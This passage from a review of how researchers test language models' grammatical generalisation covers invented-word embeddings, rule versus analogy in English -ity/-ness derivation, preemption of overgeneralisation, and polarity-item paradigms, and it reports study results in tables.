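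The design has a weakness that Kim and Smolensky's does not. Sukumaran and colleagues allowed the update to change the embeddings of all words. The transformer's embedding of "le" changed considerably, even when the learning sentences were feminine and did not contain "le". Part of the improvement may therefore come from changes to the embeddings of other words. Sukumaran and colleagues propose repeating the experiment and updating only the new noun's embedding.

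They also gave 25 native French speakers a similar task with invented nouns and kept the learning sentence on the screen. Average scores were above 75% when an article showed the gender. When the speakers had to choose between "lequel" and "laquelle", they scored close to chance on feminine nouns. So a single sentence is not always enough for people either, though the speakers may have relied on the endings of the invented nouns instead of the sentence.

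### Where the new word starts

The difference between 51 passes and a single update comes largely from the starting embedding. Kim and Smolensky's words started as random numbers, so training had to move them towards other nouns or verbs. Sukumaran and colleagues' words started between the embeddings of two nouns, so training had to teach only their gender.

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, compared the usual ways of choosing the starting point for invented nouns:

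- **Random numbers** place the word far from all real nouns, so comparing its probability with theirs reveals little.
- **The average of many nouns** gives all the invented words similar embeddings, so mentioning one makes the others more probable.
- **A rare noun's embedding with some random noise** gives words that resemble nouns but not each other. Cacioli chose this option.

The last option is suitable only if the test doesn't concern the new word's category, because the word inherits its category from the rare noun. It may also inherit the noun's number. Averaging the singular and plural of similar nouns would remove most of the number information, as Sukumaran and colleagues did for gender.

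Cacioli's careful choice of invented words did not remove the problem of similarity. Children tend to assume that an unfamiliar word refers to an object they can't yet name, and Cacioli looked for this tendency in 45 small models trained on speech to children. The models preferred an invented word as the answer in 2.7 of 8 items in the full test, where the text mentioned a familiar object and an invented one. They did so in 6.0 of 8 items in a control where the text mentioned only an invented object, leaving nothing to choose between. The preference came from the similarity between invented words, and a researcher without this control could have mistaken it for reasoning about names.

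Researchers can also build a new word's whole embedding directly instead of training it. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) does this to study "a" and "an". The choice between them depends on the first sound of the next word, but a text-only model gets no audio. Kim and Lee first trained a classifier to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an", using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "banana" and "apple". The classifier was still right on nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". It gave them a direction **d** in embedding space that corresponds to a vowel sound.

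They then drew 500 random embeddings *z* from a distribution with the same average and spread as those of real words, removed whatever part of each lay along **d**, and added a chosen amount α:

$$z(\alpha) = z - (z \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." into English, with the invented word as the object. Chinese has no equivalent of the choice between "a" and "an", so the Chinese sentence did not indicate which article to use. As α rose, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an" for most of the 500 words in all three models. The words differed only in α, so stored facts about particular words cannot explain the change.

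Kim and Lee checked their invented embeddings by measuring how far each was from the centre of the real words' embeddings and how similar it was to the nearest real word's embedding. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Distance from centre, real words | Distance, invented words | Similarity to nearest word, real words | Similarity, invented words |
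|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.111 | 1.114 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.068 | 1.069 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The distances were almost certain to match, because Kim and Lee drew the invented words from a distribution with the same spread. Comparing distances is more useful for trained embeddings, which a high learning rate can push far from all real words. The low similarity shows that no invented word is a near copy of a real one, whose behaviour the model could reproduce. It also shows that the invented words are not quite typical, since a real word usually closely resembles another.

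When Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound, changing α had only weak and inconsistent effects on their answers. A model can therefore use a property of a word correctly in a sentence but fail to report it. Nonce-word tests of grammar should have the model use the word, because questions about the word test a different ability.

Kim and Lee tested invented words only on models with about one to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Nobody seems to have published results from running Kim and Smolensky's four-category test on a large current model.

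### How long to train, and on what

The learning rate and the number of updates together determine how far the embedding moves. If it hardly moves, the score mostly reflects the embedding's initial value. Sukumaran and colleagues attribute their transformer's slower progress to the learning rate they chose rather than to weaker knowledge of gender. Comparing two models at one fixed rate can therefore make the better one look worse.

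Kim and Smolensky trained the embedding for 70 passes and kept the version that scored best on 200 further sentences of the same type as the test sentences. None of the 200 were test sentences, so the test answers did not leak. But the score comes from the best point in training, and finding that point requires knowing the right answers. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, used a separate criterion. They taught small models the invented verb "pilked" from a single example and kept the version that the models best recognised as a verb. They then tested "pilked" in a construction that was new for it, so the choice of when to stop did not depend on the result of interest.

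More examples also help for reasons beyond the extra updates. A single sentence has many accidental properties besides the category of the new word, and 51 passes over "They dax" provide no evidence about which of these properties matter. Ten different sentences have little in common except the new word's category or gender. In the French experiment, accuracy rose little beyond ten examples.

### Whether the word is really new

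"Wug" is no longer a new word. Magazine articles such as The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don’t Know About Plurals* print Berko's question together with its answer, so a model trained on web text may produce "wugs" by completing a familiar passage. "Dax" is also common in research, but its part of speech varies. Kim and Smolensky use it as a verb, Misra and Kim (2023) as an adjective and Cacioli as a noun. The widely read review by Mahowald and colleagues reprints "they dax" and "the blick" and explains that "dax" is a verb and "blick" a noun.

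Whether a nonce word such as "dax" appeared in the training text matters mainly when the word is used in a prompt. If the word has its own token, which never occurred in the training text, "dax" is only the researchers' name for that token's embedding, and they could equally call it "word 1". For prompts, researchers should generate new strings and new sentence frames, because the pattern "This is a ... There are two ..." is also well known.

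Zimmerman and colleagues show how to check whether such material is new. They searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string turned up, in at most four places per corpus and in unrelated contexts. They then tested whether the corpora could help indirectly, using word-sequence counts to predict the next token for 12 versions of their translation prompts. One version gave a token from the correct answer, and none did once they accounted for token order. They acknowledge that such checks make exposure unlikely but cannot rule it out. The checks are strongest for OLMo, whose developers publish its training data, and weaker for GPT-4o, whose training data is secret.

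### A checklist of controls

- Run the same test with familiar words. Without that score, *T* cannot be calculated.
- Test the new word before training, or without the sentence that introduces it. Across both answers, accuracy should be close to 50%.
- Change only the new word's embedding, and confirm that familiar words behave as before.
- Let each new word take each role in turn, and report the two directions separately. For adjectives and adverbs, Kim and Smolensky's BERT got 82% of the adverb contexts right but only 61% of the adjective contexts.
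- Repeat the test with several starting embeddings, and report the spread.
- Choose the learning rate and the stopping rule with other words, before running the test.
- Compare the finished embedding with those of real words, both for distance from their centre and for similarity to the nearest one.
- In prompts, use fresh words, search for them in public training data, and include a version that mentions the word without using it.
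- Give the same items to people, and accept every answer that many of them give.

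## Deciding whether success with new words reflects a rule or an analogy

A model that turns "wug" into "wugs" may have applied a rule that adds "-s" to any noun. Or it may have used analogy, comparing "wug" with stored words and forming its plural like those it most resembles, such as "bug", "rug" and "mug". A lookup table can do neither, so a correct plural rules out plain memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the model used a rule or an analogy.

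Researchers can't use regular patterns to tell whether a model is applying a rule or an analogy, because nearly all the words that resemble a new noun also follow the rule. They need a pattern in which similar words behave differently.

### Two learners and one training text

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used the English nouns that people form from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. The method has five steps:

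1. Choose a model whose training text is public. Hofmann and colleagues chose GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion parameters.
2. Extract the word pairs that show the pattern, such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity".
3. Train a rule learner and a similarity learner on those pairs.
4. Invent new adjectives, and check that neither they nor the nouns they could form occur in the training text.
5. See which learner's choices the model matches, above all on the words where the learners disagree.

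The rule learner merges word pairs that share sounds into increasingly general rules, such as "add -ity after -tive". It scores each rule by how often the rule is right for the words it covers, and lowers the scores of rules based on few words. A new word gets the ending from the highest-scoring rule that fits it.

The similarity learner has no rules. It keeps every pair and adds up the support for each ending. In a common form of the calculation, the support for "-ness" on a new adjective *x* is

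$$S(\text{-ness} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{-ness}} n_y\, e^{-d(x,y)/s}$$

Here *y* runs over the stored adjectives that take "-ness", *d* measures how different two words sound, and *s* sets how quickly a word's influence fades with distance. *n* is 1 if the learner counts each word once (by type), or the word's frequency if it counts every occurrence (by token). The rule learner also has by-type and by-token versions.

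The learners do not all form the same noun from the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule for adjectives in "-tive" gives "-ity". A similarity learner compares "pepulative" with stored words, and one of the closest is "manipulative". In GPT-J's training text, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times, so a similarity learner that counts every occurrence (token) chooses "-ness". One that counts each distinct word (type) once gives the two nouns equal weight, and the many other "-ity" words nearby lead it to choose "-ity". GPT-J chose "-ness", as the token-counting learner does.

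Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings and averaged GPT-J's choices over 12 prompts. The table gives the share of each learner's choices that matched GPT-J's.

| Ending | Example | Rules, by type | Rules, by token | Similarity, by type | Similarity, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
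| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All versions perform equally well on the regular endings, and the token-based similarity learner performs best on the variable ones. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy and that their findings refute the use of rules.

The similarity learner's lead is small for such a strong conclusion, and on "-ive" its lead over the token-based rule learner is not statistically significant. The rule and similarity learners disagreed on 46% of the "-ive" and "-ous" adjectives. If that figure applies to the two token-based versions, their average scores imply that GPT-J matched the similarity learner on about 26 of every 46 disputed words and the rule learner on the other 20. Neither learner predicts GPT-J well on these endings, where random guessing would match it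 half the time.

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument concerns real words. If regular words come from a rule, as in Pinker's account, how often "selfishness" has occurred should not matter. Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun. In all ten classes of adjective they examined, the preference was stronger for nouns occurring more than 100 times than for those occurring at most ten times. The difference was largest in the classes that varied most.

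This is good evidence against a model that stores no regular words, but weaker evidence against one that has a rule and also stores some of its results. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues trained small networks on perfectly regular artificial languages, and those networks also developed traces of individual words.

### What people do with the same adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The figures show how often each learner or model agreed with the speakers' more frequent choice.

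| Ending | Rules, by type | Similarity, by type | Similarity, by token | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 72% | 76% | 70% | 63.2% | 44% |
| -ous | 56% | 64% | 52% | 50.3% | 40% |

People behaved most like the similarity learner that counts each word once. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, while language models give too much weight to frequent words. A test of real words was consistent with this. People rate a rare word as more familiar if they can recognise its parts, as in "precancellation", but GPT-J gave such words no higher probability than other rare words.

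With 50 adjectives per ending, the similarity learner beats the rule learner in the human comparison by two adjectives for "-ive" and four for "-ous". So the experiment supports the difference between types and tokens better than it supports analogy over rules. GPT-4's low scores also come from a different method, because the researchers had no access to its probabilities and instead asked it which noun it preferred. Both models are now old, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a newer one.

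### Whether the opposition survives

The psychologist Ben Ambridge argued in 2020 that speakers store examples and form no abstractions. Misra and Kim answered in 2023 that a language model's parameters hold a compressed summary of the training examples, and that categories can arise from this summary. On their account, the model fits neither Ambridge's view nor its opposite.

Their evidence comes from BERT, where training the embedding of an invented word on one sentence moved it towards the embeddings of known words of the right category. Invented words whose embeddings started among those of known nouns or verbs behaved largely like those words without any training. A category in BERT thus seems to be a region of embedding space full of known words, together with weights that treat any word in that region in much the same way.

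A similarity learner can act exactly as a rule would. Suppose its distance *d* depends only on whether a word begins with a vowel sound, and all stored words that do take "an". The learner will then put "an" before every new word that begins with a vowel sound. If *d* depends on the whole word, a single frequent neighbour can change the answer.

So rules and analogies need not be different mechanisms, but they still predict different behaviour. The fewer irrelevant properties of a word affect a learner's choices, the more rule-like the learner is. In Kim and Lee's experiment, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an" when one property of an invented word changed, although the word closely resembled no real word. That is near the rule-like end of the scale. GPT-J's choice of "-ness" for "pepulative" is more analogical. A model may well be rule-like for one pattern and analogical for another.

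### Scores and errors in other languages

Most nonce-word studies of inflection record only whether the answer is correct. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested six models and 160 people on plurals in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, using 30 invented nouns per language, in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. Excluding BERT, which answered with words like "tree", the models did not differ significantly from people overall. Four models scored 100% in Spanish, while people's scores ranged from 84.8% in English to 95.7% in Spanish.

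The models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. Pantelidou and colleagues tried to predict their accuracy from the number of speakers, as a stand-in for the amount of training text, and from a score for grammatical complexity. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than complexity did (277.9 against 290.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better), and using both worked best. Surprisingly, the combined prediction gave higher accuracy to the more complex of two languages with the same number of speakers.

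With four languages, each predictor has only four values, so other differences between the languages could easily produce this ranking. In Catalan, for example, the plural of the invented noun "fronja" is spelled with a g, "fronges", but both people and models often wrote "fronjes".

An earlier study, *Morphology Matters* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a version of Berko's test in six languages and found that complexity predicted accuracy, while the amount of training text mattered little. The models scored highest in Vietnamese (87% and 91%), which made up only 0.03% of GPT-3's training text. But Vietnamese words do not inflect, so the right answer is often the word in the question. The two studies also measured complexity differently, so both results could hold. Dang and colleagues emphasised how unpredictable a language's word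 forms are, whereas Pantelidou and colleagues counted how many distinctions a language marks and how often it uses affixes to mark them.

Neither result decides between rule and analogy, because more text gives a rule learner more evidence and a similarity learner more similar words to copy. Pantelidou and colleagues made their nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, as in "mucumber" and "sungus", so every item closely resembles a real noun whose plural a learner could imitate. A model that writes "mucumbers" could therefore be following either the rule or "cucumbers". The errors are more informative. Some people and some models wrote "sungi", evidently by analogy with "fungi". The researchers counted this as wrong, but it is the clearest sign of analogy in the experiment.

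An average can also hide a very different pattern of answers. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) studies Spanish verbs like "poner" ("to put"). "Pongo" ("I put") shares its stem "pong-" with all the subjunctive forms ("ponga", "pongas"), while the other present-tense forms use "pon-" ("pones", "pone"). Neither sound nor meaning explains this grouping.

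Researchers trained five kinds of small transformer on tables of verb forms, then gave them 15 invented verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. Each item showed two forms of a verb and asked for a third. When a tenth of their training verbs followed the pattern, the models produced the expected stem in 43% to 49% of cases, compared with 33% for people.

| | "I" form, like "pongo" | Subjunctive forms |
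|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 27–29% |
| Three models that ignore the order of grammatical labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Two models that read the labels in order | 47–50% | 47–50% |

The three models in the second row extended the special stem to the subjunctive but not to the "I" form that defines the pattern. They seem to have learned a simpler rule based on the subjunctive alone. People tended to do the opposite. The 47% to 50% in the last row is what a model would score by picking at random between the two stems, if the two forms shown contain one each. Beating people by ten points or more is therefore weak evidence of what these models had learned.

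The invented verbs also alternate between consonants, such as the "s" and "t" in "bus-" and "but-", in a way no Spanish verb does. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models failed on the pattern or on the unfamiliar consonants. Training on more verbs with the pattern made the models worse on invented verbs but better on real ones.

### Knowing where a pattern stops

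A learner can also apply a pattern too widely. English has both "The water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water", but a rule that extended this pattern to every intransitive verb would also produce "Mom laughed the baby". Children make errors like this and later stop, although adults rarely correct them. Tests of abstract knowledge therefore need to include cases where the learner should not extend the pattern.

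Linguists have two main explanations for how learners find these limits. According to statistical preemption, people who keep hearing "made the baby laugh" where "laughed the baby" would have meant the same thing conclude that the second form is unavailable. According to entrenchment, every use of "laugh", including uses like "He laughed", counts against the forms that never occur.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, report that language models show preemption. They tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters on pairs such as "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books", and measured how much less probable the second, unconventional form was. For a LLaMA-2 model with seven billion parameters, this gap correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences across 80 verbs. The gap averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with one dominant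 competing form and 0.91 for equally frequent verbs without one. In GPT-2, the gap grew by 0.73 bits after further training on text that contained three times as much of the conventional form.

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, found almost the reverse. They trained small models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and adults. For each of six verbs, including "laugh", "cry" and "sleep", they made two versions of the text. They removed every sentence of the type "made me laugh" from one version, and the same number of other sentences with that verb from the other.

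If preemption works verb by verb, a model trained without "made me laugh" should assign a higher probability to "Tommy laughed me" than a model trained with it. In general, the models assigned it a lower probability. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn from verbs like "boil", which allow both constructions, that the two go together, so "made me laugh" becomes evidence for "laughed me". Consistent with this, after a training batch that contained "made me laugh", the probabilities of the two constructions mostly rose or fell together.

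Much of the disagreement comes from how preemption was measured. Guo and colleagues used the gap between the conventional and unconventional forms, which grows if either the unconventional form becomes less probable or the conventional form becomes more probable. Their extra training raised the probability of the conventional form directly. When Wang and colleagues computed the same gap for their own models, three of the six verbs seemed to show preemption, even though exposure to "made me laugh" had made "laughed me" more probable. Guo and colleagues also gave their extra training to a finished model, which may have already learned the restriction, and they accept that training from scratch is the stronger test.

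Wang and colleagues' result is limited to one construction and small models. The text also contained only 15 sentences of the relevant type for "smile" and 31 for "sneeze", so removing them changed very little. But when the researchers removed all 7,452 sentences of this type, for every verb, a weak preemption effect appeared. For most of the six verbs, the effect was about as large when they removed only the sentences with verbs like "laugh" and kept those with verbs like "boil". The models thus seem to learn something about where the pattern stops from the whole class of verbs, which is more abstract than keeping a record for each verb.

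In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested whether models extend such limits to invented words. English speakers avoid putting certain adjectives that begin with "a-" before a noun. They say "the cat that was asleep" and not "the asleep cat", though "the sleeping cat" is fine. In a 2011 experiment, people extended this restriction to invented "a-" adjectives. Bonial and colleagues gave the models different invented adjectives, such as "asneld". The table shows how often people and models put the adjective before the noun.

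| | Real a-adjectives | Other real adjectives | Invented a-adjectives | Other invented adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |

All four models follow the restriction for real words, but for invented words the difference nearly disappears or reverses. A failure to recognize the type of word doesn't explain this, since the models sorted the invented adjectives into the two groups almost perfectly when asked.

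This counts against analogy as well as a rule. "Asneld" looks like "asleep" and "afraid", so a learner that follows similar words should avoid "the asneld cat". Bonial and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate what occurs in its training text but has nothing to imitate when a combination is missing. That would explain why models copy the plural of "fungus" but not the restriction on "asleep". The comparison with people is loose, because people produced their own sentences while the models chose between two. With 40 adjectives in each column, a five-point gap for a model is a difference of two adjectives.

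Restrictions tied to meaning seem easier to extend to new verbs. For example, people say "sold her the document" but avoid "dragged her the document". After four sentences that showed whether an invented verb meant something like "sell" or "drag", GPT-5.4 chose this construction more often for the "sell" type, by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 22.5 for real verbs. GPT-4o-mini's difference was 22.5 points for invented verbs and 30 for real ones. The other models lost at least half of their difference or had shown none with real verbs.

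Bonial and colleagues contrast this caution with coercion, in which the sentence changes the meaning of a word that doesn't fit. In "I drank the bottle", "bottle" means the bottle's contents. After sentences that introduced "glempkit" as a container, models had to choose between "he sipped the glempkit" and a sentence that treated an invented substance as a container. Two human judges preferred the first kind of sentence in 94% of cases, Qwen3-32B in 85% and GPT-5.4 in 75%. Three other models scored between 49% and 55%, close to guessing. The stronger models can extend a construction to a new word when the word's meaning supports this, but they are much worse at rejecting extensions that the meaning doesn't support.

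### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The most direct experiment is to change which words similar to an invented word appear in the training text, while keeping the general pattern the same. Researchers could delete "manipulativeness" from the training text, as Wang and colleagues deleted "made me laugh", retrain the model and test "pepulative" again.

Miniature languages allow even tighter control. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) adapts for language models an experiment first run with adults and children. The learner sees nine invented nouns, some with the regular plural ending "-ka" and others with irregular endings, and then forms the plurals of six new nouns. By varying the share of regular nouns, researchers can test whether the learner switches to "-ka" for every new noun or uses each ending about as often as it occurred.

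| Experiment | A rule predicts | Analogy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words less and less like any real word | Level accuracy | Falling accuracy |
| Removing one frequent neighbour and retraining | Almost no change | A changed choice for words near it |
| Miniature language with mostly regular nouns | "-ka" for every new noun | A mixture of endings |
| Invented words from a restricted class | The restriction holds for all of them | It holds best for those most like real members |

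The last experiment needs to measure the avoided form alone, so that a rise in the competing form isn't mistaken for caution. All four experiments should also test people on the same items, because people also depart from the rule with answers like "sungi". The first and last experiments work on any model that gives probabilities. Removing a neighbour from the training data requires a model small enough to train repeatedly, so for the largest models researchers can only compare words whose neighbours already differ.

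## Comparing scores across paradigms of one phenomenon

Someone who learns the word "daxes" from one sentence can then say "the daxes are asleep" and "the daxes that my neighbour feeds are asleep". Tests with invented words usually cover one kind of sentence at a time, so they can't show whether a model uses the same knowledge in both kinds. Benchmarks contain several paradigms for most phenomena, but a phenomenon's score is an average over its paradigms, so it doesn't show which words the model got wrong in which paradigm.

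### What four scores of 90% leave open

Suppose a test puts the same 100 nouns into four agreement paradigms, and a model gets 90 nouns right in each. If it fails on the same ten nouns every time, it gets the other 90 right in all four paradigms. If it fails on a different ten each time, it gets only 60 right in all four. If failures in one paradigm are independent of failures in the others, the expected number is about 66 (100 × 0.9⁴).

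For *k* paradigms with the same accuracy *a*, the share *J* of items that the model gets right in all of them has these limits:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-k(1-a)\bigr) \;\le\; J \;\le\; a, \qquad J_{\text{independent}} = a^k$$

The limits depend on accuracy, so comparing *J* between a strong model and a weak one is misleading. A simple measure of cross-paradigm consistency is how far *J* has moved from independence towards its upper limit:

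$$C = \frac{J - a^k}{a - a^k}$$

| Source of the errors | Right in each paradigm | Right in all four | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the wrong number for ten nouns | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| It has the number of 80 nouns and guesses afresh on the other 20 | 90% | 81% | 0.64 |
| Errors fall at random, whatever the noun | 90% | 66% | 0 |
| Each paradigm causes trouble with a different ten nouns | 90% | 60% | −0.23 |

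A high *C* means that the errors come mainly from particular words, as they would for Wei and colleagues' noisy learner. But a model that stores word pairs can also have a high *C* if each noun keeps the same verb in all four paradigms, because a missing association between "sisters" and "bake" will cause errors in all of them. Giving each noun a different verb in each paradigm distinguishes the two models. The model that stores word pairs will then fail on different nouns in different paradigms, while the noisy learner will still fail everywhere on a noun it has recorded with the wrong number.

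Researchers can't calculate *C* from BLiMP's published scores, because the program that generated the sentences chose the words for each paradigm separately. The closest published result is Yu and colleagues' comparison of each noun's scores across templates. Goodale and Mascarenhas swapped colour words, so their test measures consistency when the vocabulary changes rather than the construction.

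Current models rarely fail on agreement, which makes the calculation harder. At 99% accuracy in each of four paradigms, *J* must lie between 96% and 99%, a range of only three nouns in a set of 100. A better method in that case is to record the difference in log-probability for every noun and correlate these differences between paradigms, as Yu and colleagues did. Even at 90% accuracy, 100 nouns are too few, because the margin of error on *J* is about nine percentage points, or 0.4 on the scale of *C*. Reducing that margin on *C* to 0.12 takes about 1,000 nouns.

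### Scoring both versions of an item

A model can score consistently across paradigms without having learned the grammatical rule. For example, a model that always prefers plural verbs scores 100% on every paradigm whose subjects are all plural. Adding the singular version of each sentence reduces its average to 50%. A stricter rule gives credit for a noun only if the model gets both versions right, preferring "The author laughs" to "The author laugh" and "The authors laugh" to "The authors laughs". Under this rule, the model that always prefers plural verbs scores 0%, and a model that guesses scores 25% instead of 50%.

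Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, applied a rule of this kind to 34 sets of English test items. Most sets use four versions of each sentence, and an item counts as correct only if several comparisons all come out right. One set tests sentences like these:

| Opening | "... was eat a hot meal" | "... was a hot meal" |
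|---|---|---|
| What he did after coming in from the rain ... | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| What he devoured after coming in from the rain ... | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

The model must assign a higher probability to "eat a hot meal" after "did" than after "devoured", and the reverse for "a hot meal". Each comparison keeps the ending and changes the opening, so the result doesn't depend on which ending is more common. Chance is about 25% across the 34 sets. Five of the sets also have a longer version, with an irrelevant phrase before the critical word, to check whether a model still succeeds over the extra distance.

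A score on a test with a chance level of 25% is stronger evidence of generalisation than the same score on BLiMP, where chance is 50%. If a model has the right generalisation for some share of the items and guesses on the rest, a score of 60% implies that it has the generalisation for 20% of the items on BLiMP and 47% on the other test.

### One set of polarity items, five methods

Agreement paradigms are easy to compare because linguists largely agree on what they have in common. Paradigms for negative polarity items (NPIs) are harder. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) lists three things a learner must master: which expressions are NPIs, which contexts license them, and what structural relation must hold between the two. A model can learn one of these without the others.

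*Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) varies the licenser, the negative polarity item (NPI) and the NPI's position separately. It uses 136,000 generated sentences with "any" or "ever" in nine licensing environments, such as negation, conditionals and questions. In the acceptable sentence "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery", replacing "whether" with "that" removes the licenser, and replacing "ever" with "often" removes the NPI. Moving "ever" in front of "wonder" takes it out of the licenser's scope, the part of the sentence in which an NPI can occur. Eight of the environments allow all eight combinations of licenser, NPI and position, which form five minimal pairs.

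They then tested BERT on this material with five methods.

| Method | Criterion | Result for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements | A classifier trained on top of BERT labels each sentence correctly | Perfect if the training covered the same environment, uneven otherwise |
| Strict pairs | The classifier labels both sentences of a pair correctly | Near perfect for the presence of an NPI, worse for licenser and scope |
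| Lenient pairs | The classifier gives the acceptable sentence the higher score | Near perfect for all three |
| Filling a blank | BERT, without further training, gives the right word the higher probability | 76% to 93% for the NPI, very uneven for the licenser |
| Probing | A small classifier reads a feature from BERT's internal states | Near perfect for the presence of a licenser, inconsistent for scope |

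BERT's knowledge of NPIs looks almost complete on the lenient version of the minimal-pair test, but not on the strict version. Suppose a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 gives the acceptable sentence a score of 0.9 and the unacceptable one 0.8. The pair passes the lenient test because the acceptable sentence scores higher, but fails the strict one because both sentences are classified as acceptable. Every pair that passes the strict test also passes the lenient one, so the lenient score can reach its ceiling while real differences between environments remain.

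The fill-in-the-blank method is the most like an ordinary minimal-pair benchmark, and it gave the least uniform results. BERT recognised the right licenser especially well in conditionals, under "not" and with "only", and badly with quantifiers such as "every" and with superlatives. The test sentences may explain part of this unevenness. Twenty people rated each of 500 sentences, and the majority accepted only 55% of the supposedly acceptable ones with quantifiers. But the majority also accepted 38% of the supposedly unacceptable sentences with conditionals, where BERT did well, so human uncertainty does not fully explain where BERT did badly.

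Language models also do poorly on questions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports tests of next-word LSTMs on the same corpus, in which simple questions were the worst environment, at 72%. GPT-2 scored a similar 67% on BLiMP pairs like "Should Monica ever grin?" and "Monica should ever grin", but that score compares whole sentences, so it also depends on how likely a sentence is to begin with "Should" or "Monica". The LSTM study avoided this by comparing only the probability of the NPI after each opening, and questions still had the lowest score.

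### Eight polarity items in nine contexts

All seven NPI paradigms in BLiMP use "ever", and the licensers are negation, "only" and direct questions, so a high average on them is evidence about one word in three contexts. This is not enough, because NPIs do not all behave alike, as DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy*. They took a table of eight NPIs in nine contexts from the linguistic literature.

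| NPI | Contexts that license it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| any (before a noun), ever | 9 of 9 | None |
| remotely, any ("any better") | 8 of 9 | Superlatives ("the greatest laws that ...") |
| yet | 7 of 9 | "Which" questions, "all of the ... that" |
| anymore, squat | 2 of 9 | All except negation and "the only ... that" |
| exactly | 1 of 9 | All except negation |

"Yet" is acceptable with superlatives, where "any better" is not, and the reverse holds for "which" questions. So NPIs don't fall on a single scale from least to most restricted. A model that learned one general rule, "NPIs go in these nine contexts", would pass all of BLiMP's NPI paradigms but be wrong about 26 of the table's 72 combinations.

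DeCarlo and colleagues tested 89 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. For each NPI, they measured how much more probable the word was in each context than in a plain statement such as "Laws have done any harm", and correlated the results with the table. "Ever" had a fairly high correlation in models of all sizes, and "yet" a much lower one. "Exactly", which only negation licenses, had one of the highest correlations, and DeCarlo and colleagues suggest that a word with a single licensing context may be easier to learn.

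The comparison between "ever" and "yet" is less informative than it seems. All nine contexts license "ever", so the only unlicensed sentences for the correlation are the plain statements. DeCarlo and colleagues say they excluded these, but they presumably kept them for "ever", since the correlation would otherwise be undefined. In that case, a model did well on "ever" by giving it a higher probability in the nine contexts than in a plain statement, whereas for "yet" it also had to separate seven contexts from two. The result for "exactly" doesn't have this problem.

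Results also varied by context. All three types of model did best on conditionals, which the word "if" makes easy to recognise. For left-to-right models, the correlation was near zero in sentences like "I wonder which laws have done any harm". Larger models were not reliably better in every context. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results can't show how today's largest models would do on the 72 combinations.

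### Questions, islands and parasitic gaps

Filler-gap dependencies are a second phenomenon in which the average score hides large differences between paradigms. The filler is a question word such as "who", which requires a gap later in the sentence. Four versions of a sentence show the basic pattern.

| | Gap after "with" | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| "who" | I know who you talked with yesterday. (acceptable) | I know who you talked with Mary yesterday. (unacceptable) |
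| "that" | I know that you talked with yesterday. (unacceptable) | I know that you talked with Mary yesterday. (acceptable) |

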